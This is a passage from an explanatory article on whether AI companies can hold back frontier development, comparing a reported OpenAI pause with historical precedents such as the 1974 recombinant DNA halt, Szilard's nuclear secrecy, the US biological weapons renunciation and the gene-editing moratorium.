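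A company may lose less by holding back than one would estimate from simple arithmetic. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left. His claim is plausible, but nobody can observe how many would have resigned otherwise. Lotz reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

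### Earlier cases of restraint

The most famous example of scientists holding back comes from biology. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after another scientist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the halt with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous work. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared dangers did not appear.

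As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the 1974 halt on a few kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. Berg's own restraint came first, so the case supports the idea that one careful researcher can help persuade others. But the general halt lasted only about seven months, and most of the scientists worked at universities and depended on public funders, who could enforce the rules that followed. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that such an agreement would be harder to reach once many scientists worked for companies. AI developers have investors, products and rivals in other countries. However, a halt on training frontier models may be easier to monitor, because training one takes a large data centre, whereas a small laboratory could have broken the 1974 halt unnoticed.

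Physicists had less success in 1939, when Leo Szilard, who feared a German atomic bomb, asked colleagues not to publish research on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, which was enough to defeat the plan. The group published its results that spring, and within days two German chemists had written to their War Office about nuclear explosives. Secrecy worked better in 1940, when Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists later rejected graphite after a misleading measurement of their own.

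The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. This helped bring about the 1972 treaty banning them, which the Soviet Union secretly violated. American restraint influenced Soviet promises much more than Soviet behavior. The United States also risked relatively little, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up superintelligence might have no comparable protection from a rival that built it.

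Among the precedents, a declaration on human gene editing comes closest to the wording of the Statement on Superintelligence. In 2015 an international summit declared it irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created such babies. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and no open race followed. The norm survived because his violation affected a few children and left everyone else able to respond. That may not be true of the first violation involving a superintelligence.
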